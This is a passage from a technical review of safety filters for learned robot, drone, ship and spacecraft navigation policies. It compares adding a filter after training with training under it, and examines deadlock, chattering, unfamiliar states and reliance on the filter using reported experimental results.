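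### Recent tests on robots and drones

Three studies from 2026 report results for trained policies with and without a safety filter. None of the filters guarantees safety in the tested setting, so the studies show how preventing crashes affects goal-reaching but do not measure the effect of a hard constraint. All three studies use filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may approach the edge of the safe region.

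*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies with hardware tests. A wheeled robot with a single camera had to reach a goal within 50 seconds while a person walked nearby. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the corrections of a "teacher" filter that knows the true positions of the robot and the obstacles. They tested the resulting filter in three places on three navigation policies: one trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning, and ViNT, a general navigation network trained on data from many robots. Each of the nine combinations had 100 simulated trials with the filter and 100 without, using the same starting points, goals and human movements. The researchers then ran 180 trials on a real robot, with five people who did not appear in the training data.

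*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested a quadrotor in simulated forests, using a policy learned by imitation and a camera that covered only 73 degrees. The filter remembers obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera sees them and limits movement in directions outside the camera's view. If the drone gets too close to an obstacle, the filter backs it up along its own path and then nudges it towards the next waypoint.

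The third study, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), tested a learned policy among up to 20 obstacles, using action projection as the safety filter. The table gives the result for 20 obstacles.

| Test | Goal reached | Collisions | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, simulation | 48.9% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 13.9% | 4.1% → 12.1% |
| Yoo and colleagues, real robot | 41.1% → 68.9% | 56.7% → 21.1% | 2.2% → 10.0% |
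| Lee, simulated drone | 21.1% → 52.2% | 72.2% → 22.2% | 6.7% → 25.6% |
| *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* | 80.6% → 89.2% | 19.4% → 10.8% | 0% → 0% |

The real-robot figures pool all nine combinations, with 90 runs in each condition. Ten runs are too few to judge any single combination, but goal-reaching rose in all nine, by 20 to 40 points. On both the real and simulated robots, a little over three quarters of the drop in collisions was matched by more arrivals, and the rest by more timeouts. Yoo and colleagues attribute the additional timeouts on the real robot to the filter slowing it down in crowded areas.

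Lee's result comes from 180 simulated missions, each flown with and without the filter. The filter raised the success rates of six versions of the policy by 30.0 to 34.4 percentage points. Lee revised the filter after early trials, so the 144 missions not used for those revisions are the better test. In those missions, the first version of the policy succeeded 52.1% of the time with the filter, almost the same rate as in the full set. The gain for this version was largest in the densest forests, where success rose from 6.7% to 46.7%. However, the policy was very weak without the filter, and even with it failed in nearly half of its missions at speeds of little more than 1 m/s.

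A filter can also cause crashes. In a pilot test of Lee's first design, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera. The later version keeps such obstacles in memory and moves the drone more cautiously where the camera can't see.

In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, arrivals and collisions add up to 100% of runs both with and without the filter. No run timed out, so arrivals rose by as much as collisions fell. Some collisions remain with the filter. When many obstacles are nearby, there may be no action within the robot's physical limits that satisfies every constraint.

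### When preventing crashes lowers goal-reaching

Yoo and colleagues also tested two older filters on the same simulated trials. SAFER-Splat raised goal-reaching in all nine combinations of policy and place. NeRF-CBF raised it in three, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. Its worst result was with the imitation policy in a lobby, where goal-reaching fell from 65% to 22%. Collisions there fell from 35% to 24%, but timeouts rose from none to 54%.

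This 43-point drop is as large as the one in the ship study, even though the unfiltered robot crashed in more than a third of its runs. NeRF-CBF tries variations of the proposed action and stops the robot if none passes its check. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this reduces progress near a moving person. They adapted both older filters from methods designed for stationary surroundings, so the comparison may favour their own filter. It still shows that filters can have opposite effects on the same policy in the same place.

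A filter's strictness can have a similarly large effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) varied a parameter α that controls how quickly a planned motion may approach an obstacle. At α = 0, the strictest setting, the filter intervened in 90.8% of steps and the planner succeeded in 46.8% of scenarios. Success peaked at 75.6% with α = 0.20. At α = 1, the planner reached the goal in 99.0% of scenarios, but more of its motions hit obstacles.

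In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) found a comparable trade-off for a robot arm that trained under its filter while balls flew towards it. When they doubled the share of actions that the filter replaced at the start of training, from 15% to 30%, the trained arm reached about 0.5 targets per second instead of 0.7, and the average time before a collision rose from 69 seconds to more than 80. Neither study tested the same system without a filter, so they show how strictness affects performance but not whether filtering helped overall.

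Finally, a filter can only give a policy another chance to reach the goal, and the policy may still fail. In Yoo and colleagues' simulated lobby, ViNT timed out in 32% of trials even without a filter. Adding their filter lowered its collision rate by 19 percentage points, but arrivals rose by only 9 points, while timeouts rose by 10. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* describes the same limit. Its filter can help free a stuck agent, but it can't compensate if the policy never learned to reach the goal from that position.

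## Why does a policy trained without the filter fail under it?

A safety filter changes what a policy's actions do, and training without the filter gives the policy no experience of that change. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this by treating the filter as part of the environment. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let ψ(s, a) be the action that the vehicle actually carries out when the policy proposes a. Under the filter, the policy then faces

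P_ψ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, ψ(s, a)).

Training without the filter fits the policy to P, but in deployment the policy runs under P_ψ. The two differ only where the filter intervenes, so any explanation of the mismatch loss must involve those interventions. The policy may keep repeating a blocked action, end up in states it rarely met in training, fall back on poorly ranked second choices, react wrongly because it can't observe the filter's memory, or run out of time. Researchers have clearly isolated only the repetition of blocked actions, and mostly with hand-designed controllers. The evidence for the other explanations is indirect.

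### A grid example

For example, suppose an agent on a grid has its goal ten cells straight ahead and an obstacle in the fifth cell. Each move takes the agent one cell forward, back, left or right. A policy trained without a filter learns to move one cell left, ten cells forward and one cell right. It always reaches the goal, in 12 moves.

Engineers now add a filter that requires the agent to stay at least two cells from the obstacle, which rules out the eight cells around it. The filter replaces any move into those cells with "stop". The agent steps left, moves forward three times, and then proposes a fourth forward move, which the filter blocks because it would bring the agent diagonally next to the obstacle. The policy is deterministic and the agent's position has not changed, so the policy receives the same observation and proposes the same move until time runs out. Success falls from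 100% to 0%.

A policy trained under the filter passes two cells to the side and always reaches the goal, in 14 moves. The constraint loss is therefore zero and the mismatch loss is 100 points, even though obeying the rule adds only two moves. Moving forward from the fourth column is part of a shortest path without the filter but achieves nothing under it, and a policy can learn this only by training under the filter.

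*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that keeps an agent a minimum distance from lava tiles in a grid world, which limits the risk of slipping into them. The agents trained either with the filter or without one, so the experiment does not measure how much performance a policy loses when the filter is added only after training.

### Deadlock

The grid agent is in deadlock, meaning the policy and the filter together hold it in place. Deadlock does not require a learned policy. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a filter to a controller that reaches its goal from every state can make the system stop somewhere other than the goal.

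In their analysis, a function h(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The filter makes the smallest change to the controller's command that keeps h from falling too quickly. Take the simplest case, in which the controller sets the robot's velocity directly and the filter treats corrections in all directions alike. Away from the goal, the robot then stops at a point x* exactly when

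h(x*) = 0 and u(x*) = δ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

Here u(x*) is the velocity the controller commands, and ∇h(x*) points straight away from the obstacle. The robot is therefore on the boundary, and the controller is steering it directly at the obstacle. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, which in this case is the whole command. If the controller aimed slightly to one side, the sideways part would remain and the robot would slide along the boundary.

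The condition does not depend on how quickly the filter lets the robot approach the boundary, so relaxing that setting does not change the robot's stopping points.

Some stopping points are harmless. A robot that heads straight for its goal in a plane with one round obstacle has a single stopping point, on the far side of the obstacle from the goal. It gets stuck there only if it approaches exactly along the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre, and any small sideways disturbance lets it slip past. Mestres and colleagues show that a bounded obstacle in a plane always produces an odd number of stopping points, 2l − 1, of which l are of this harmless kind, called saddle points. If there are three stopping points, two are saddles, but the third can attract the robot from a whole region around it. The researchers also construct a nonconvex obstacle for which every controller of the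 type they study has such an attracting point. Filters can also make a system circle forever or move ever further away.

These proofs show that deadlock can occur without distribution shift. Without the filter, the controller reaches the goal from every state, so the filter can't push the robot into a state the controller can't handle. The conflict between the controller's command and the filter's is enough to cause failure. Learned policies rarely come with a proof that they reach the goal from everywhere, but they can deadlock in the same way, because the stopping condition depends on the command at that point, not on whether the controller was learned.

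Training under the filter does not prevent every deadlock. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that accepts a learned action only if a backup policy could still bring the robot safely to rest. If the backup policy can only hold a robot that is already at rest, the filter rejects every action that would start the robot moving, so it never moves. No policy could reach the goal under this filter, so the drop in goal-reaching rate is a constraint loss.

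### Chattering

Chattering occurs when the policy drives the vehicle towards the boundary of the safe region, the filter pushes it back, and the policy drives it forward again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured this on a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023). They instructed the drone to fly back and forth along a line, up to 1.5 m either side of the centre, while the filter allowed only 0.75 m. The standard, hand-designed controller did not take this boundary into account, so it kept commanding the drone to cross it.

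The researchers compared two filters. The one-step filter makes the smallest possible correction to the next command. The ten-step filter simulates the controller's next ten commands and keeps the total correction small, giving less weight to later corrections. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps each.

| Measure | No filter | One-step filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|
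| Variation in commands | 2.59 m/s | 30.26 m/s | 6.18 m/s |
| Overall size of corrections | – | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |
| Largest correction | – | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Steps with a correction | – | 76 | 194 |

The one-step filter made the commands vary almost twelve times as much as without a filter. Some of this increase came from staying within the limits, which the unfiltered drone broke. But the ten-step filter enforced the same limits and removed nearly nine tenths of the increase, so most of it came from looking only one step ahead. With the ten-step filter, the drone's oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

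The ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often because it started correcting earlier. The share of steps on which a filter intervenes, which many studies report, is therefore a poor measure of chattering.

The team also used a simulated cart that balances a pole to test two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Again, the commands varied less when the filter looked further ahead, with reductions of up to 73% across the learned and hand-designed controllers. The filter's model of the cart was almost exact, so modelling errors can't have been the main cause of the chattering. However, the researchers chose starting states from which the unfiltered controllers broke the limits at least five times. They also did not measure goal-reaching, so their results show that chattering happens and what reduces it, but not how often it stops a policy from reaching its goal.

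On Kim and colleagues' laser-scanner robot, adding the loop rule, which forbids repeated actions, raised the unsafe policy's goal-reaching rate by 7 points. Repetition therefore caused some of that policy's failures, but most had other causes or took a form that the rule did not catch.

### Unfamiliar states

Krasowski and Althoff explain the ships' mismatch loss of almost 39 points differently. They suggest the filter probably leads the agents into states they explored rarely or never during training. A neural network still produces an action in such a state, but training has done little to make it a good one.

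Errors of this kind can compound. If a policy recovers from each intervention with probability 0.9, and five interventions are independent, it recovers from all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. This example is illustrative and isn't fitted to the ship data. The observed fall from 91% to 48% is equally consistent with five interventions at a recovery rate of 88% or a single one at 52%. Real interventions are also unlikely to be independent, because a ship already off its usual route may be more likely to need another.

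In the ship study, the filter can produce observations that the policy could not have met in unfiltered training. The agent's own actions accelerate or slow the ship by at most 0.048 m/s², while the emergency controller may use up to 0.24 m/s². Because the ship's current acceleration is one of the agent's 27 observations, the policy may receive an input five times as large as any it met in training when it regains control. Some distribution shift is therefore very likely, but this doesn't establish that the shift caused the failures.

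A policy trained with a filter can also fail without it. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma et al., 2025) trained agents under a filter to drive a wheeled robot to a goal in a small arena with one obstacle, and then switched the filter off. The agents had learned to reach the goal, but without the filter they drove through the obstacle, both in simulation and on the real robot. The network that estimates future reward gave high values to positions inside the obstacle. The filter had steered the agents away from those positions during training, so they had little chance to learn that a collision carries a 10-point penalty.

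This result links poor decisions to states that training had largely excluded, which is the main claim of the distribution-shift explanation. But the researchers removed a filter, while the ship study added one. Guerrier and colleagues also added the filter to an agent trained without it, as the ship study did. That agent had never learned to reach the goal even without the filter, so its failure under the filter doesn't help identify the cause.

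Unfamiliar states don't always lead to failure. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) added a filter to already trained policies for managing diabetes and tested them on simulated patients not used in training. For strong policies, the filter increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13–14%. This is probably because staying safe is most of the task in diabetes care, so blocking a dangerous action directly improves the result. A ship must also reach its goal, so avoiding collisions is only part of its task.

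Where the filter leaves the vehicle also matters. A filter that accounts for the goal, like Pham and colleagues' safety layer, probably keeps ships closer to their usual routes than an emergency controller that ignores the goal.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the policy fails because the filter puts it in unfamiliar states or because the filter keeps blocking its actions. Researchers could save the ship's state just after an intervention, switch the filter off, and let the policy continue from there. If the policy still missed the goal far more often than it does from familiar states with a similar distance and time remaining, the unfamiliar state would be the cause. If it usually reached the goal, repeated blocking would be the more likely cause. Krasowski and Althoff do not report running this experiment.

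### Poorly ranked second choices

Under action masking, the policy has to choose among the actions the filter allows. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the usual rule, in which the filter sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

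Suppose the grid agent reaches the point where the filter blocks its path, and the original policy gives these probabilities:

| Move | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97% | 0% |
| Back | 1.5% | 50% |
| Right | 1% | 33% |
| Left | 0.5% | 17% |

Only a move to the left leads around the obstacle at the required distance, and it is now the least likely of the three permitted moves. Training did little to correct this ranking, because the agent rarely tried these moves and reached the goal almost every time however it ranked them. An agent that always takes the most probable permitted move steps back, moves forward again and returns to the same decision. A mask can therefore trap an agent in a loop even though it always permits a useful action.

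The ship filter creates the same kind of choice when the agent must give way, because it permits only verified turns. A policy trained without the filter may rarely have chosen those turns, so its ranking of them may be almost arbitrary. This explanation remains a proposal, since Krasowski and Althoff do not examine the ranking. One way to test it would be to compare the policy's goal-reaching rate with the rate from picking at random among the permitted turns. If random choice did just as well, the policy's ranking would contain no useful information.

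### The filter's memory

Many filters can respond differently to the same state and action at different times, so ψ(s, a) does not fully describe them. Lee's drone filter keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, and Kim and colleagues' loop rule depends on the robot's recent actions.

The ship filter stores which traffic rule currently applies and which manoeuvre is under way. An emergency, for example, can continue after the condition that triggered it has ended. The emergency controller can therefore be in charge in one encounter and the agent in another, even when the ships' positions, speeds and headings are the same in both. None of the agent's 27 observations shows which mode is active or how much of a manoeuvre remains. The same proposed action can thus have different effects under the same observation, and the policy cannot directly tell these cases apart.

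The hidden mode cannot by itself explain most of the ships' mismatch loss, because the agent trained under the filter doesn't observe the mode either and still reached the goal in 86% of the constructed encounters. The hidden mode might still do more harm to a policy trained without the filter, which has had no chance to learn which manoeuvres usually follow which situations. Engineers couldn't add the mode to a finished policy's observations without retraining it, because its network has no input for the mode, and retraining would also change everything else the policy had learned.

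*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. The filter therefore relies on an estimator that uses past observations and actions to work out which states are possible. Agents learned faster when they were given this estimate, but the filter itself sped up learning more. This suggests that information about the past is useful during training, but it does not show how much a policy's performance drops when a filter with memory is added only at deployment.

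### Running out of time

A detour or delay causes a failure only if it pushes the agent past the time limit. If the limit on the grid were 13 moves, even the policy trained under the filter would fail, because it needs 14. The entire loss would then be a constraint loss, although the agent would be one move short of the goal.

A time limit can also turn a temporary deadlock into a failure. In the earlier example, where the filter replaces unsafe moves with "stop", a slightly random policy might have a 5% chance, each time it is blocked, of stepping further left instead of trying to go forward again. After that step, it takes the shortest permitted path. With a limit of 30 moves, the agent has time for 17 attempts, so it reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%. With the same policy and filter but a limit of 100 moves, it has time for 87 attempts and succeeds about 99% of the time.

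Carr and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their filter permits only actions after which the agent can still be certain of reaching the goal eventually. With this filter, every policy that keeps trying all permitted actions will eventually reach the goal. The proof sets no limit on how many steps this takes, and it does not cover the deterministic grid policy, which never tries other actions. A filter that only avoids danger guarantees less, because it may let the agent enter a state where the filter has to block every action.

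Many ships stopped or left the navigational area before the time limit, so running out of time does not explain all of their failures. The ships are also unlikely to have frozen as the grid agent did, because their filter does not replace unsafe actions with "stop" and their observations include the time remaining. Unfamiliar states or poorly ranked turns seem to explain ships wandering out of the area better than repeated blocking does, but this is only a guess without a count of each type of failure.

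## How much does training under the filter recover?

Training under the filter recovered about nine tenths of the ships' lost goal-reaching, because the safe agent reached the goal in 86.3% of the constructed encounters. When adding a filter after training lowers performance, the share that training under it recovers is

recovered share = (G_trained − G_late) / (G_free − G_late),

or the mismatch loss divided by the total fall. For a drone that follows a path, the share was about two thirds. For a spacecraft with an extremely intrusive filter, it was zero. In many other tests, the filter cost nothing when researchers added it after training, so there was no loss to recover, although training under it often improved performance further.

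### A drone that follows a path

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated Crazyflie drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The task is path tracking, so the measure is return (the sum of rewards) instead of a goal-reaching rate. The reward at each of the 250 steps is exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance in metres from where it should be. A perfect flight would score 250, but no safe flight can reach that score because the permitted space is 5% smaller than the figure.

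The researchers changed ordinary training in three ways, which they tested separately and in every combination:

- **Filtered actions.** The drone carries out the filter's corrected action, while the learning algorithm, PPO, records the action that the policy proposed and the result that followed. The policy thereby learns what its proposals lead to under the filter.
- **Penalised corrections.** Each correction reduces the reward r to r − α‖a − a_safe‖², where a is the proposed action, a_safe is the corrected one and α sets the size of the penalty. A larger correction therefore costs more.
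- **Safe resets.** The simulator draws a random starting state and asks the filter whether it can keep the drone safe from there. If it can't, the simulator draws another.

All three changes together gave the highest return and the fewest violations in training. The table compares this combination with standard training, in which the agent has no filter and loses a fixed amount β for each step that breaks a limit. Each row averages five training runs, tested from the same 100 starting states.

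| Training | Penalty | Return, filter off | Return, filter on | Variation in commands, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 222.1 | 200.2 | 16.4 m/s |
| Standard | β = 0.01 | 229.0 | 208.3 | 10.0 m/s |
| Standard | β = 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | 4.7 m/s |
| Standard | β = 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | 3.2 m/s |
| Under the filter | α = 0.1 | 11.2 | 212.6 | 9.4 m/s |
| Under the filter | α = 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 | 7.5 m/s |
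| Under the filter | α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 m/s |
| Under the filter | α = 100 | 202.3 | 202.4 | 3.0 m/s |

Adding the filter after training lowered the unpenalised agent's score by 21.9 points. The best agent trained under the filter scored 13.9 points higher than the filtered unpenalised agent, recovering 63% of the loss. A drone that stayed a constant 24 cm from its target would score the same as the unpenalised agent without the filter. The equivalent distance is 33 cm for the unpenalised agent with the filter and 28 cm for the agent trained under it.

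Much of this recovery did not require the filter in training. Adding a penalty of β = 0.1 to standard training raised the filtered return by 10.1 points, and training under the filter added only 3.8 more. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that training under the filter improved returns by up to 7.3% over the unpenalised agent and up to 2.0% over the best penalised one. The averages in the table imply slightly smaller gains of 6.9% and 1.8%. The paper reports no significance test for the gain over the best penalised agent, and returns varied by about 14 points between runs and starting states.

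The effect on chattering also depends on the penalty. The researchers report that commands varied up to 75% less than the unpenalised agent's, but the table implies 82% less at α = 100. At α = 1, which gave the highest return, commands varied 54% less, but still more than those of the standard agent with β = 0.1.

Running the filter made each training step about five times slower (11.6 ms instead of 2.3 ms). Agents with filtered actions and safe resets needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but would still have taken about twice as long. On a real drone, where every training flight takes time and risks a crash, needing fewer steps could matter more than the extra computation.

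The researchers softened the filter's hard constraints so that it could exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it found no safe solution. It exceeded them in 0.22% of training steps and never in the tests. The unpenalised standard agent exceeded them in 82.8% of its training steps.

In flights on a real Crazyflie, with a maximum return of 375, the unpenalised standard agent scored 263.5 and the one with β = 1 scored 311.7. The best agent trained under the filter scored 316.1, which is 20% higher than the unpenalised agent but just over 1% higher than the penalised one. The filter made training steps only 14% longer here, because the more detailed simulator was already slow.

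### Spacecraft docking

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger experiment with 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Docking is closer to navigation. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. It fails if it arrives faster and crashes, drifts more than 200 m away, or exceeds its limit on time or control effort.

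The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Hamilton and colleagues tested four versions of it. Two use action replacement, in which a backup controller takes over, and two use action projection. Within each pair, the explicit version uses a set of safe states defined in advance, while the implicit version simulates the backup controller to check whether it could keep the spacecraft safe.

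The researchers tested every agent with the filter on and off, so the results for agents that had trained without it directly measure the effect of adding a filter after training. The table gives the share of successful dockings for agents trained with PPO. Penalised agents that trained without the filter lost reward for breaking the speed limit, and those that trained under it lost reward each time it intervened.

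| Task and filter | No penalty: no filter | Filter added after training | Trained under the filter | Penalty: no filter | Filter added after training | Trained under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit replacement | 47.4% | 59.6% | 85.3% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 88.2% |
| 2D, implicit replacement | 26.6% | 73.4% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 73.1% |
| 2D, explicit projection | 37.1% | 61.0% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 93.3% |
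| 2D, implicit projection | 19.8% | 48.7% | 96.1% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 94.8% |
| 3D, explicit replacement | 23.2% | 28.2% | 59.8% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 93.6% |
| 3D, implicit replacement | 27.1% | 35.2% | 50.2% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| 3D, explicit projection | 28.1% | 43.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| 3D, implicit projection | 25.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

Without a penalty, adding the filter after training raised success in seven of the eight set-ups. Training under it raised success by a further 15 to 47 points in the same seven. Both gains probably occurred because the spacecraft has to arrive slowly and the filter slows it down. The ship filter, by contrast, often turns the ship away from its goal.

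For agents trained with a penalty, adding the filter after training changed success by less than 3 points in those seven set-ups. These agents had already learned to obey the speed limit on all but about one step per episode. The projection filters still intervened often, on up to 138 steps per episode, but their corrections were small and did not stop the spacecraft from docking.

In six set-ups, penalised agents that trained under the filter did better than those that received it only after training, by 1 to 25 points. Part of this advantage comes from better learning rather than from adapting to the filter. With explicit replacement in two dimensions, for example, agents trained under the filter docked in 89.2% of runs even with the filter off, compared with 68.3% for those trained without it.

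Individual comparisons are unreliable. The four groups of two-dimensional agents trained without a filter had the same task, so their success rates when tested without one should differ only by chance. Yet those rates ranged from 20% to 47% for agents trained without a penalty and from 68% to 93% for agents trained with one. The only large result against training under the filter, an 18-point gap with implicit replacement, comes from the set-up in which the penalised agents trained without a filter did best. The gain for unpenalised agents is better supported because it recurs across seven set-ups.

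Some of these filters also failed to keep the spacecraft within the speed limit. Unpenalised agents trained under the explicit replacement filter in two dimensions had an average return of −22.5 with the filter on, and only the speeding penalty can lower the return that far. With the implicit replacement filter in two dimensions, these agents had average returns of about 2, which give no sign of speeding, so that filter is a better test of a hard constraint.

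Training under the filter recovered nothing for implicit projection in three dimensions, where the filter intervened on almost every step. Penalised agents fell from 79.6% to 3.4% when they received the filter after training, and agents trained under it reached only 2.9%. Three groups that trained under it in different ways had the same average return to four decimal places. This suggests that the filter controlled the spacecraft regardless of what the policy proposed, which would explain why training didn't help.

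Recovery also depends on which action the agent records when the filter intervenes. In another variant, Hamilton and colleagues stored the filter's corrected action as though the policy had proposed it. PPO agents trained this way docked in less than 3% of runs. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration. The failure also fits Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' rule that algorithms such as PPO need a record of what the current policy proposed, because they learn from that policy's own choices.

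The team also trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and favours varied actions. They conclude that PPO benefits more from a filter, and suggest that this is because SAC explores near the safety limit, where the filter blocks some actions and so prevents it from learning their effects. The docking results are weak evidence for PPO's greater benefit, because SAC agents rarely docked with or without a filter and the reward values had been chosen for PPO. On the pendulum, both algorithms succeeded almost every time in ordinary training, leaving little room for improvement.

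### Learned filters on walking robots

Two methods from 2026 train the task policy under a neural network filter. Both build on a theorem by Oh and colleagues about perfect filters, but a learned filter is imperfect and gives no hard guarantee.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game. In the symmetric version, two robots race to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. In the asymmetric version, an attacker must reach a line before time runs out while a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robots to play with the filter active.

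They also trained robots with four other methods and tested each with and without the same filter. Early termination ends a training episode at the first violation. The fixed and adaptive penalties lower the reward when a violation occurs, while constrained policy optimization limits the expected number of violations. Arrows in the table show the change from adding the filter after training.

| Training method | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: safe episodes | Asymmetric: games won | Asymmetric: safe episodes |
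|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Trained under the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

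Wu and colleagues' claim that adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points holds only for the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, the filter lowered win rates by 22 points for robots trained with early termination and by 14 points for those trained with an adaptive penalty. The researchers observed that robots trained without the filter repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting their play.

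With the filter on, the robots trained under it had a win rate 23 percentage points higher than the best of the other robots in the symmetric game, and 28 points higher in the asymmetric one. These gaps are not directly comparable with the ships' mismatch loss, because a win rate depends on the strength of the opponents and every win is another robot's loss. The filter was also not the only difference in training, since the other robots had to learn safety and the game together.

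*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect by removing the filter from training while still applying it afterwards. In Car-Circle, a driving benchmark, this change cut average return from 19.2 to 9.0. In a simpler task, moving a point along a line, the best possible controller scores −219.4. The policy trained under the filter came within 1.3 points of that score, while the one trained without it fell 11.1 points short.

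Each result averages three training runs, and the return in Car-Circle varied widely among the runs trained without the filter. The filter also differed between the two conditions, because it learns partly from the policy's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a good filter is harder to learn when the policy proposes more unsafe actions.

They also tested a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. For comparison, they added a different, hand-designed filter to an ordinary walking policy after training. The table shows the results for two settings of that filter.

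| Walking policy | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Hand-designed filter added after training, stricter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Hand-designed filter added after training, looser | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Trained under the learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At equal safety, the policy trained under its filter kept 97% of the unfiltered return, while the policy with a filter added after training kept 90%. The looser setting nearly closed this gap but led to about 10 more unsafe runs in 4,096. If an engineer can tune a filter this well, training under it may add little.

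When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, the policy trained under the filter had a lower return than the one with the added filter (80.0 against 115.5), although they were about equally safe, at 85.5% and 84.5%. Under the learned filter, the robot responded to a hard push by falling away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. This kept the robot clear of people but ended its walk. A policy can adapt to its filter and still perform worse at the task if the filter prioritizes something else.

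### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained under a filter may come to depend on it and perform much worse with the filter off. Guerrier and colleagues' wheeled robot, for example, drove through an obstacle when its filter was off. In two-dimensional docking with implicit replacement, unpenalised agents trained under the filter succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. The filter slows the spacecraft whenever it approaches too fast, so the agent has little reason to slow down by itself.

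Penalising interventions reduced agents' dependence on the filter but did not always remove it. With the same filter, penalised agents succeeded in 73% of runs with the filter on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions the corresponding rates were 89% and 92%, so these agents did not depend on the filter to dock. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence also varied with the random seed among agents in the same set-up.

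The penalty was small, at 0.001 per intervention, whereas agents trained without the filter lost at least 0.1 for each speeding step. The team left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, but the drone study tested it. With α = 1, the drone's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers turned off the filter. With α = 10, the return was 210.7 with or without the filter. The larger penalty therefore stopped the average return from depending on the filter, and it lowered the filtered return by less than 2%. The drone still needed the filter to stay within its limits, although it broke them less often without it.

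The choice of test also explains why the docking and ship studies seem to disagree. In the docking study, Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the most effective method is to train without a filter but with a penalty for violations, while the ship study's results favour training under the filter. Hamilton and colleagues ranked agents by their performance with the filter off, whereas Krasowski and Althoff needed ship agents that work with it on. When agents are tested with the filter on, most of the docking results also favour training under it.

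If a vehicle always runs its filter, the policy's dependence on the filter does not lower the goal-reaching rate. That dependence matters if the filter can fail or if engineers want to remove or replace it later.

The ship study also shows a limit to the docking team's advice. Its rule-reward agent was trained with a penalty too, but it still broke the rules often and lost 43 points under the filter. The penalised docking agents lost almost nothing because they rarely broke the speed limit. A penalty in ordinary training can therefore replace training under the filter only if the agent learns to obey the constraint well enough that the filter has little to change.

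### Phasing out a filter and fine-tuning a policy

Carr and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to do without a filter. Their agents trained for 5,000 episodes on six grid tasks. In some runs, the researchers switched the filter off after 1,000 episodes. In others, they applied it from that point with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

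| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
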